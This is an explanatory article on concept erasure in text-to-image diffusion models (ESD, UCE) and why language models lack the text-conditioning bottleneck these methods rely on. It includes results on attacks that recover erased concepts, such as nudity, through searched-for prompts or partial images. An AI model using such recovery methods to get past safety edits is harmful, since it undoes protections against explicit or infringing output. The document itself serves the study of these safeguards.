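# Why language models lack the text-conditioning bottleneck that concept erasure in image generators relies on

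## How image generators and language models receive a prompt

Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as an artist's style, a celebrity's face or a field of knowledge. Most work under that name concerns text-to-image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) date the field's growth to 2023 in their survey, *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*. Researchers who work on language models pursue the same aim but usually call it unlearning, and they often apply it to a specific list of facts or documents. Xie and colleagues use "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training data, and "concept erasure" for suppressing a meaning regardless of which examples the model learned it from. The language-model literature distinguishes the two less firmly. For example, *Unlearning That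 Lasts* (2025) describes the goal as deleting knowledge about certain facts or concepts while keeping the model useful.

Whether an erasure method built for image generators can also work in language models depends a good deal on how each model receives a prompt.

### One prompt in Stable Diffusion

Suppose a user types "a street in the style of Van Gogh" into Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator on which many erasure researchers test their methods. Stable Diffusion consists of three networks: a text encoder, a denoising network (a U-Net), and a decoder that produces the picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design.

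Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to real images and having the network predict that noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until a picture remains. Rombach and colleagues reduced the computation required by running this process on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, the latent for a 512 by 512 pixel image has 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each, about one forty-eighth as many numbers as the pixels need.

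A tokeniser cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the text encoder converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in context. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the encoder is CLIP, an existing network that the developers left fixed while they trained the U-Net. In Hugging Face's tutorial *Understanding pipelines, models and schedulers*, the encoder processes the prompt before denoising starts, and the program then supplies the same embeddings at each of the 25 denoising steps.

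The embeddings enter the U-Net through cross-attention, layers in which the image being generated reads from the encoded prompt. Each such layer computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q contains a "query" vector for each position in the latent image. K and V contain a "key" vector and a "value" vector for each token of the prompt. The product QKᵀ scores how well each image position matches each token. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key vector, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function then converts each position's scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives a weighted average of the value vectors. For a position that will become sky, "Gogh" might have a large weight and "street" a small one.

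The cross-attention layer computes its keys and values by multiplying the text embeddings by two learned matrices. This matters for erasure because editing those matrices changes what the words contribute without changing the rest of the network. Although Stable Diffusion's first version is old, cross-attention is still in use, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes it as a basic building block of many leading text-to-image diffusion models.

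The U-Net's other layers have no text input. In self-attention layers, the queries, keys and values all come from the image, so one part of the picture can influence another. Convolutional layers combine neighbouring positions. The prompt still affects these layers indirectly, because they process features that cross-attention has already altered, but they also make their own contribution to the image. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) compared two similar images of cars that Stable Diffusion had made from different prompts. The cross-attention contribution depended on whether the prompt contained the word "car", whereas self-attention helped to form the car in both images.

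### Guidance, and the model without a prompt

Image generators usually exaggerate the effect of the prompt. The standard technique is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced as a way to give up some variety among the images in return for higher quality in each. At every denoising step the network makes two predictions of the noise, one with the prompt and one without it, and the program combines them:

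ε̃(z, c) = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

Here z is the noisy latent, c is the encoded prompt, ε(z, c) is the prediction with the prompt, ε(z) is the prediction without it, and w sets the strength. With w = 0 the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction. The same expression can take another form:

ε̃(z, c) = ε(z) + (1 + w) · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

The bracket contains the difference the prompt makes to the network's prediction, and guidance multiplies that difference. Hugging Face's tutorial multiplies it by 7.5, which corresponds to w = 6.5. If the network predicts 0.20 for some number in the latent without the prompt and 0.30 with it, the guided value is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95.

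This requires a network that can also make a sensible prediction without a prompt. Ho and Salimans trained one network to predict both with and without the condition by randomly replacing it with an empty placeholder. They note that two separate networks would also work, but that using one is simpler. CompVis dropped the text 10% of the time when it trained versions 1-3 and 1-4 of Stable Diffusion. To make the prediction without a prompt at generation time, the program encodes an empty string and passes it in place of the prompt.

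Erasure also uses the prediction without a prompt as a target, called the no-prompt reference here. Reversing the sign of the bracketed term gives negative guidance, which pushes a prediction away from what a concept's name would add.

### One question in a language model

Suppose a user asks a language model "Where was Mary Shelley born?" As in an image generator, a tokeniser first cuts the question into tokens, sometimes in odd places. In an example from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model then looks up a vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied has 48 layers, and their other model, GPT-J, has 28.

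Each layer makes two additions to the vector at every position:

new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

Only the attention update can bring in information from other positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on each position separately, and researchers often regard MLP layers as a kind of memory for facts. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in GPT-2 and GPT-J. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes large language models in the same terms, so this outline is still in use after Geva and colleagues tested it on earlier models.

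GPT-type language models use self-attention, in which the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. The original transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. The decoder received information from the source through cross-attention. Rombach and colleagues adopted cross-attention for image generation. GPT-type models were instead designed with only a decoder, so they have no separate encoder to supply information through cross-attention.

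To answer the question, the model assigns a high probability to "London", and the program picks that token and appends it to the sequence. The model then predicts the next token from the question and "London" together, and this process, called autoregressive generation, repeats until the answer ends. *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) expresses each step as a probability for the next word given all the words before it. A mask lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions, so a new token never changes the vectors the model has already computed for earlier tokens.

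Once "London" is in the sequence, the model handles it exactly as it handles "Shelley". It looks up the vector in the same table, runs it through the same layers, and lets every later token attend to it. Chat systems insert markers to show where the user's turn ends and the reply begins, but those markers are tokens too. The same weights process the prompt and the answer as one sequence.

A diffusion model also feeds its output back in, since each denoising step starts from the result of the previous one. But the unfinished image enters through the image input, and the text embeddings don't change.

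Language models also have no separate channel for retrieving a fact. Geva and colleagues traced this retrieval in short prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. They blocked attention between chosen positions over a few layers at a time and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers lowered that probability by up to 60%. From this and related tests, they describe a process in which early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the last token of its name. Information about the relation ("is owned by") then moves to the end of the prompt, and attention in the upper layers extracts the attribute that fits. They saw this extraction step in roughly 70% of predictions, in two models that are small by present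 standards, so the rest may rely on other routes.

### Changing what a model does

Nearly all these methods change the weights of an already trained model. Fine-tuning means training such a model further, on new data or towards a new objective. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources for large models. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adapters, which need fewer resources. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter has 16,000. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA reduced the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

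Unlearning needs two collections of text. The forget set is the material that the model should lose, and the retain set is the material on which its behaviour should stay the same. Most methods, as *Unlearning That Lasts* sets out, minimise a weighted sum of a loss on each:

total loss = λ₁ · (forget loss) + λ₂ · (retain loss)

The retain set is harder to specify than the forget set because a developer can list what a model should forget, but not everything else it should still know. In an example from *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), a model that has forgotten the Challenger disaster should still know about the Columbia disaster and other facts about the space shuttle Challenger. The choice of examples in the retain set therefore strongly affects how far the forgetting spreads.

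A common retain loss uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x))

The KL divergence is zero when the original and edited models give every token the same probability. If the original model gives "London" a probability of 90% and all other tokens together 10%, and the edited model gives these two options 50% each, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark of fictitious facts, includes a method that raises the model's error on the forget set while keeping this divergence low at each token of the retain set. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) lists the same KL term among the standard retain losses.

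### Storage and access

Where a network stores a piece of knowledge is a separate question from which inputs can retrieve it. Here, an access route means one way of asking for a fact: a particular wording, language, direction of question or chain of reasoning.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, separated storing facts from retrieving them in a controlled experiment. They invented 100,000 people, wrote a short biography of each, and trained small language models on the biographies from scratch. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography, with its sentences in a fixed order, the models could memorise the texts and still score close to zero on the questions. Accuracy rose sharply when the training data stated the same facts in several wordings or shuffled the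 sentences. Models trained on these varied texts linked a person's details to the person's name. With a single text, the models linked the details to other words in the biography, so a question about the name did not retrieve them.

Large commercial models show a milder form of the same gap. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that preceded it, and as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two phrasings in each direction. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but fail when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without step-by-step reasoning ("thinking")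 before the answer. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not produce directly. The study did not examine the weights, so it tested storage only by prompting the models under very favourable conditions. It still shows that a wrong answer does not prove a fact is absent, and the same caution applies to a model that stops answering after an edit.

The distinction also holds for image generators. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe the prompt as the means of extracting knowledge from the U-Net. Using causal tracing, which tests layers one at a time, they find much of that knowledge outside cross-attention.

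### The claim

Most erasure methods for image generators fine-tune the U-Net, particularly its cross-attention layers, according to *M-ErasureBench* (2025). Others edit the cross-attention weights directly or steer the image while it forms, and *TEA* (2026) classes these as training-free. Many erasure methods are forms of prompt-keyed erasure, in which a particular prompt or name for the concept both defines the training and triggers the effect.

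According to the claim examined here, prompt-keyed erasure suits image generators because a concept named by the user can reach the generator only through a separate text pathway, a restriction called the text-conditioning bottleneck. Language models have no such pathway, and on this view the method's five assumptions, including that one name covers all requests, fail for text. If so, erasing a concept under its name would close one route to it but leave others open.

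## Erased Stable Diffusion: removing a concept by its name

Gandikota and colleagues set the pattern for prompt-keyed erasure in 2023 with Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). Newer methods outperform it, but researchers still use it. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) includes ESD as a baseline, and *FADE* (2026) uses ESD's training objective to remove concepts from video generators.

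When ESD appeared, developers who wanted to keep explicit pictures out of an image generator could filter its output or retrain it. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter, but anyone could switch it off because the code and weights were public. For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit images from the training data and retrained the model, which took 150,000 hours of processor time. The new model still produced some explicit images. With ESD, a developer supplies the name of a concept, such as "Van Gogh", and a short round of fine-tuning changes the weights to remove the concept, without a filter or a new dataset.

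### From a probability to a training target

Let P(x) be the probability that the original model generates image x without a prompt, and P(c | x) the probability that image x shows the concept c. Gandikota and colleagues start by dividing one by a power of the other:

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η

The exponent η (eta) sets the strength of the erasure. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the results need rescaling to add up to one. Suppose two images are equally likely under the original model, but the first shows Van Gogh's style with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.01. With η = 1, the division makes the second 90 times as likely as the first.

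This seems to require a classifier that can recognise the style. Bayes' rule avoids the need for one, because it expresses P(c | x) through probabilities that the generator has already learned:

P(c | x) = P(x | c) · P(c) / P(x)

P(x | c) is the probability of the image when the prompt names the concept. Substituting this into the first formula, taking logarithms and then taking the gradient with respect to the image gives

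∇ log P_new(x) = ∇ log P(x) − η · [∇ log P(x | c) − ∇ log P(x)]

P(c) has dropped out because it is the same for every image. Each remaining gradient is a "score", which gives the direction in which to change an image to make it more probable.

A diffusion model predicts noise, but a noise prediction is nearly a score. Ho and Salimans give the relation as ε(z) ≈ −σ · ∇ log p(z), where σ is the noise level of the latent z. Every term in the formula above carries the same factor −σ, so noise predictions can replace the scores:

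target(z, c) = ε₀(z) − η · [ε₀(z, c) − ε₀(z)]

Here ε₀ is the original model and ε₀(z) is the no-prompt reference, so the target is the original model's prediction under negative guidance.

If the original model predicts 0.2 for one number in the latent without a prompt and 0.8 with the prompt "Van Gogh", the name adds 0.6. With η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, as far below the no-prompt prediction as the prompted prediction was above it. Ordinary guidance then enlarges the change during image generation. At the usual multiplier of 7.5, the original model's guided value was 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.6 = 4.7. If the edited model reaches its target and its no-prompt prediction stays at 0.2, the guided value becomes 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.6) = −4.3.

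Training uses two copies of the denoising network, one frozen and one trainable. The trainable copy partly denoises an image from the prompt "Van Gogh". The frozen copy then makes two predictions for this partly denoised image, one with the prompt and one without, and the program combines them into a target. The program then adjusts the trainable copy to move its prompted prediction closer to the target. Gandikota and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times with one image at a time. They needed no pictures by Van Gogh, because the model's knowledge of the style provided the training signal. *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026) calls the idea simple and intuitive but inefficient, since every update requires running the image generator up to some intermediate step. It also notes that ESD tends to erase too much.

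Part of the reason may lie in the first formula. Dividing by P(c | x) also changes the relative likelihood of images that don't show c. If two images show Van Gogh's style with probabilities 0.01 and 0.0001, neither looks like a Van Gogh, yet division raises the second's likelihood relative to the first a hundredfold. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, argue that the correct factor is 1 − P(c | x), which treats these two images almost alike (0.99 and 0.9999). Using this factor in the same algebra, they find that the strength should vary with the image, in proportion to P(c | x) / (1 − P(c | x)). That ratio is 9 for an image with probability 0.9 and about 0.01 for one with probability 0.01, so the push nearly vanishes where the concept is absent, whereas with a constant strength it continues. In a one-dimensional test with a known answer,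 constant negative guidance missed the right distribution and the varying kind matched it, although they warn that the failure may be less severe in many dimensions.

Their criticism concerns guidance applied during image generation, but ESD is trained to match the same constant-strength formula. It is also somewhat unclear what the corrected formula should target. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) points out that when users can type anything, "not the concept" does not describe one coherent class of images. The derivation is therefore better as a motivation for ESD than as a guarantee of what the edited model will generate.

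### ESD-x and ESD-u

The target specifies what the model should predict, but a developer must also choose which weights to change. Gandikota and colleagues propose two versions. ESD-x fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, which they describe as a "gateway to the prompt". ESD-u fine-tunes all the layers of the U-Net except the cross-attention layers.

The choice of which layers to train affects how far the erasure spreads. When ESD-x erased "Van Gogh", his style disappeared from images whose prompts named him, and images in other artists' styles changed little. ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from those other images. Both versions train on the same name, but it reaches the layers that ESD-u changes only through image features, and other prompts can produce similar features.

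The narrow effect of ESD-x is an advantage when a living artist wants the model to stop imitating their work, since other artists may not want their styles removed. Gandikota and colleagues use the broader ESD-u to remove nudity because a model can produce explicit images from prompts that contain no explicit words.

### What the experiments measured

To test the removal of artistic styles, Gandikota and colleagues chose four contemporary artists (Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng) and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. They showed 13 people five real works by an artist and then one more image, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. Each participant gave about 170 ratings.

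Real works by the artist scored 3.85 on average, so people were unsure even about genuine art. The unedited model's imitations scored 3.21, about the same as real works by a similar human artist (3.16). ESD-x lowered the imitations' score to 1.12, close to the bottom of the scale. The two baselines, Safe Latent Diffusion and using the artist's name as a negative prompt, scored 2.00 and 2.22. Both steer the image during generation and leave the weights unchanged.

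The participants also rated images in the style of artists whom the edit was supposed to leave alone. These scored 2.92 with ESD-x, 2.50 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.44 with the negative prompt, compared with 3.21 for the unedited model. ESD-x therefore damaged the other artists' styles least. All the prompts in the removal test named the artist, as in "Art by [artist]" or "A design of [artist]". The study shows that ESD-x works well when the user types the name it was trained on, but it did not test prompts that describe the style in other words.

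The nudity test addressed that question more directly. It used 4,703 prompts from I2P, a collection that tends to produce inappropriate images even though many of its prompts contain no explicit terms. A detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and ESD-u reduced that number to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced 417.

Gandikota and colleagues also used I2P to compare the two versions. They measured the share of images generated from prompts in the benchmark's "sexual" category that automatic classifiers flagged as inappropriate. The share was 35% for the original model, 23% for ESD-x and 12% for ESD-u, with both versions at strength 3. Because ESD-x lowered the share, the prompts must have called up the concept partly through cross-attention, even where they did not name it. But ESD-x achieved only about half the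 reduction that ESD-u did.

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* tested object removal by training ten ESD-u models, each of which erased one class, such as "golf ball" or "chain saw". The models generated 500 images per class from prompts of the form "an image of a [class name]", and an image classifier labelled the results. On average, the classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of images, down from 78.2%. Its accuracy on the nine other classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%, so erasing one class damaged the others.

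Individual classes varied widely around these averages. Erasing French horns cut their recognition from 99.6% to 0.4%, but it also cut accuracy on the other classes from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing churches cut their recognition only from 73.8% to 54.2%. The church model often left out the most distinctive features, such as crosses, but still drew the building.

A higher strength removes more of the concept and also does more damage. Gandikota and colleagues measured both effects in ESD-u models with "nudity" erased:

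| Strength (η) | Reduction in nudity | Reduction in classifier accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising the strength from 1 to 10 removed a little over half of the remaining nudity, but it increased the loss of accuracy on unrelated objects almost fivefold. The main results use strength 1.

### Editing the entrance directly

ESD-x takes a thousand training steps. A second group of methods computes the new cross-attention weights in one calculation, known as a closed-form edit. The best-known is Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues published later in 2023 in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*.

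UCE changes only the two matrices that turn text embeddings into keys and values. Let W_old be one of these matrices and c the embedding of an artist's name. The edit looks for a new matrix W that gives c the output which the old matrix gave to some harmless replacement c*, such as "art". At the same time, W should leave a list of other concepts where they were. This amounts to minimising

Σ over E ‖W·cᵢ − W_old·cᵢ*‖² + Σ over P ‖W·cⱼ − W_old·cⱼ‖²

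where E is the list of concepts to erase and P the list to preserve. Because the expression is quadratic in W, setting its derivative to zero gives the best matrix directly:

W = (Σ over E vᵢ*·cᵢᵀ + Σ over P W_old·cⱼ·cⱼᵀ) · (Σ over E cᵢ·cᵢᵀ + Σ over P cⱼ·cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

with vᵢ* = W_old·cᵢ*. The calculation takes less than a minute. Afterwards, a prompt that names the artist supplies the image layers with roughly the keys and values that "art" used to supply. For nudity, the replacement is the empty prompt.

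UCE works more purely through text conditioning than ESD-x does, since its edit uses no images, noise predictions or denoising steps. It redirects a name before the image layers receive it, and those layers can still generate everything they could before.

On the same ten object classes, UCE reduced recognition of the erased object from 78.2% to 2.6%, compared with 12.6% for ESD-u. Accuracy on the other classes was 79.8%, compared with 63.2% for ESD-u, even though Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues had listed no concepts to preserve. Recognition of churches fell to 8.4%. So when the prompt names the object, changing how the model processes the name can work better than changing the layers that help generate the object.

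The order reverses for nudity on the I2P prompts. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues report that ESD-u reduced nudity by 64% and UCE by 49%, about as much as ESD-x. They attribute the similarity between UCE and ESD-x to both methods editing cross-attention. The original ESD experiments found an 83% reduction for ESD-u, so these percentages are comparable only within one paper.

UCE also has a limit on the number of edits. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased different numbers of artists from a list of 1,000 while preserving the rest. Image quality held up until about 100 erasures. At 500, the usual measure of distance from real photographs (FID, where lower is better) had risen from 14.5 to 72.4, and the images no longer matched their prompts well. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes later related methods, including EMCID, which handles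 more than 1,000 edits at once. *Empty SPACE* adapts the UCE calculation to return a sparse matrix, one with many zeros. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, report that across this whole family of methods, weak edits leave traces of the concept and strong ones spoil the images.

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues present UCE's formula as a generalisation of two earlier methods, one of which, MEMIT, edits facts in language models. A closed-form edit can therefore work on both language models and image generators. In Stable Diffusion, however, the edited matrices receive only the output of a text encoder.

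Many newer image generators have no separate cross-attention layers. In FLUX, for example, text and image pass through shared attention. *EraseAnything++* (2026) reports that developers cannot apply ESD and UCE directly to such models, and that adapted versions remove concepts only partially. But FLUX still has a text encoder whose output must enter the generator, and that entry point remains a practical place to edit. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) moves the closed-form edit to embedding layers. Kumar and colleagues choose the narrow layer between the text encoder and the generator, which they call a bottleneck "through which all conditioning signals must pass". They replace this layer with a small network that reproduces its output from separate features, and disable the features that belong to the unwanted concept. On FLUX, this removed styles with up to 21 percentage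 points more accuracy than the baselines.

### Five assumptions

ESD and UCE depend on five assumptions about the model they edit, and each one enters at a particular step.

The assumption of a separate text pathway enters when the developer chooses which weights to change. ESD-x and UCE edit only the layers that read the encoded prompt, which removes a concept only if requests for it have to pass through those layers. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that this condition fails for some concepts, and they introduced ESD-u because nudity can appear without being named. Later attacks that recover erased concepts give further reason to doubt the assumption.

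The training loss contains a single prompt, c, so the erasure has to spread from that prompt to every other way of requesting the same thing. Gandikota and colleagues tested this with the Eiffel Tower. They used ESD-x to erase five paraphrases, among them "Parisian Iron Lady" and "A famous landmark of Paris", and then generated 100 images from prompts that said "Eiffel Tower". The original model drew the tower in 79 of them and the edited models in 38 on average, so the erasure reached beyond the exact words, but almost half of the towers remained. They report similar results when they erased the name and prompted with paraphrases.

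How far the erasure spreads to another expression also depends on how similar the model's noise predictions for the two expressions are. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) erased "nudity" with ESD and compared the model's noise predictions for related words before and after. The prediction for "naked" shifted considerably, while those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" changed little. In the original model, the prediction for "naked" was also the closest to that for "nudity".

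The target starts from ε₀(z), which represents what the model would draw without a prompt and should therefore be free of the concept. This is a reasonable assumption for a single painter, because without a prompt the model draws on its whole range of training images, and only a small share of them resemble his work. The latent z may cause a problem, though, because during training it comes from an image that the model has partly denoised under the prompt "Van Gogh". If his brushwork is already visible there, the frozen model may continue it even without the prompt. Subtracting the bracketed term pushes the target past the reference and may compensate for this. UCE doesn't use partly denoised images, but it also needs a replacement, such as "art" or the empty prompt, that does not bring the concept back.

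ESD-x edits the cross-attention layers and leaves the image layers unchanged, so the image layers can presumably still develop a concept once it begins to appear in an unfinished image. The method works if the edited cross-attention keeps the concept from starting to appear. Stable Diffusion makes this easier because its text embeddings stay fixed, so the edit acts on the same words at every denoising step. The edit has less to act on when the image drifts towards a concept that the prompt does not name, which fits the weaker results of ESD-x on the I2P prompts.

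**The erased concept must not be derivable from what remains.** Gandikota and colleagues count changes to other concepts as interference, and the second sum in UCE's formula explicitly holds those concepts in place. Preserving them is harmless only if they do not together supply what the edit removed. Xie and colleagues describe a related premise behind the whole field, that a model represents different concepts at least partly separately. In the church example, the edit removed the crosses but left a building that the classifier still often recognised as a church, which shows how loosely that premise can hold. Even so, a user who wants to rebuild an erased object from its parts has to know what those parts are and describe them in the prompt.

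## How much of an image generator's knowledge depends on the text pathway

Methods such as ESD-x and UCE edit only the layers that take in the prompt. Whether this removes a concept or only stops prompts from producing it depends on where the generator stores the concept and whether anything besides the prompt can trigger it. Most of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion. It supports fairly well the claim that concepts are accessed through the text pathway, but not that they are stored there.

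### Tracing a concept through the network

Basu and colleagues used causal tracing to find the components that carry a concept from the prompt to the picture. The technique compares three runs of the model. The first uses an ordinary prompt, such as "A photo of an apple in a room". The second adds random noise to the embedding of the word "apple", so the picture no longer matches the prompt. The third keeps the corrupted embedding but replaces one layer's activations (the intermediate numbers it produces) with those from the first run at every denoising step. If the apple returns, that layer's activations were enough to supply the missing information, and the layer counts as a "causal state".

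Basu and colleagues repeated this test layer by layer for objects, artistic styles, colours and actions. They used 168 captions for objects and 560 for styles. They measured how well each image matched its caption with CLIP-Score, an automatic measure, and set the threshold using human judgements.

The text encoder had only one causal state, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject's name (for example, "Gogh" in "Van Gogh"). This state was the same for all four kinds of attribute.

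The U-Net, by contrast, had causal states in many layers, and their positions depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer, for example, could restore a style but not an object, a colour or an action. Cross-attention layers mostly failed to restore attributes, apart from one in the middle of the network that could restore actions. Self-attention layers and convolutional residual blocks restored much more.

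A concept's name passes through one point in the text encoder, but the visual knowledge it calls up is spread across many parts of the generator. An edit at that point can therefore be quick and effective while leaving the knowledge in place. Basu and colleagues made such an edit by changing one matrix in the encoder's first self-attention layer, using a closed-form calculation that takes less than a second. Removing 50 artists' styles at once this way lowered the average CLIP-Score between the images and the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. The same edit in the encoder's other self-attention layers did not produce the intended changes.

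The edit did not work for every prompt, however. After Basu and colleagues removed Van Gogh, the prompt "Starry Night painting" still produced his style. They also redirected "Eiffel Tower" to the Taj Mahal, but the tower still appeared in response to a prompt for the scenery of Paris. They acknowledge that the concepts remain in the U-Net and that a suitable prompt might still elicit them.

In a further test, Basu and colleagues restored one residual block and replaced the whole text embedding with noise in every later cross-attention layer. The object still reappeared, so the later layers could draw it without the text embedding. However, the restored activations came from a run conditioned on the prompt. The test shows that the text can have its effect early in the network, but not that the object would appear without any text input.

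### Newer models

*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) repeated the tracing on more models and found no single causal state in SD-XL, which combines two CLIP-type encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses a different encoder called T5. The results suggest that a single causal state arises only when a CLIP encoder is the only text encoder.

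Instead of restoring a layer, the researchers then gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. Most layers might receive "a house in the style of Monet" while the chosen few received a version without the artist's name. If Monet's style disappeared from the picture, the chosen layers controlled it. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two adjacent layers were enough to control style. In SD-XL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, groups of three to five controlled styles, objects and facts such as who holds an office. DeepFloyd also had small controlling groups, but their location changed with the prompt. For example, different groups controlled "the British Monarch" and "the President of the United States".

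This result is compatible with the earlier finding that cross-attention is mostly not causal, because the two tests measure different things. Causal tracing tests whether one layer can restore a concept while the others still receive a corrupted prompt. The newer test measures whether a concept survives when a few layers no longer receive its name. A layer can be important for receiving the name but unable to restore the concept by itself. The 2024 results therefore support a narrow point of access in SD-XL too, in the cross-attention layers rather than at one position in the text encoder, but they do not show that those layers contain the knowledge.

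### Telling an image generator to forget

If a model reaches a concept through its name, the other words in the prompt should make little difference. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?* with prompts that asked a model to forget a concept and then draw it, such as "Please forget anything about Vincent van Gogh" followed by a request for his picture. The models still drew the concept.

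Zhang and colleagues used the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to compare the embedding of each full prompt with that of a plain description such as "a photo of" the concept. They measured cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. An instruction to forget the concept lowered the similarity by only 0.045 on average, and prompts that repeated the concept's name without the instruction scored about the same. Deleting the concept words from the prompt lowered the similarity by 0.241, while deleting instruction words such as "forget" raised it by only 0.027.

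The same pattern appeared inside the U-Net. Cross-attention layers gave some weight to the instruction words, but the weight on the concept words hardly fell. In the finished images, the average similarity to the concept changed by less than 0.001.

These results support treating the name as a key. The name largely determines what the generator receives, regardless of the rest of the sentence, so an edit to the name's encoding acts on the most influential part of the prompt. But the experiment did not test whether other words can call up the same concept, so the name may not be the only key.

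The study was also small, with ten concepts and eight images per concept for each type of prompt, and it used CLIP both to analyse the text and to score the images. The main prompt is somewhat contradictory, since it includes a request for the thing the model should forget. Zhang and colleagues report that requests for an image that did not rely on Van Gogh's style also failed, but they give only a few examples.

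The failure may come more from CLIP's training than from the separate text pathway. CLIP learned to match images with captions, and captions rarely mention what is absent from an image. Zhang and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not extend to generators that process text in a fundamentally different way.

### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

An edited model that no longer draws a church when asked for one may have lost the ability to draw churches, or it may only respond differently to the word. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) calls the first possibility destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance. Destruction makes the concept itself unlikely, so the model should fail to produce it whatever form the request takes. Avoidance stops the prompt from steering the model towards the concept, but the underlying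 knowledge may survive.

Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three artistic styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Besides UCE and the two versions of ESD, they included four methods that aim to be more thorough:

- RECE repeats closed-form edits to remove embeddings that could bring the concept back.
- STEREO searches for prompts that defeat the erasure and trains against them.
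- The task-vector method first trains the model to produce more of the concept, then moves the weights in the opposite direction.
- Gradient ascent directly trains the model to make the concept less likely.

Some probes of the edited models searched for inputs that would bring the concept back, some supplied part of an image, and one altered the denoising process. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the concept. For the third column, the original model ran the first fifth of the denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts that the edit should not have affected.

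| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched-for input | Image begun by original model | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

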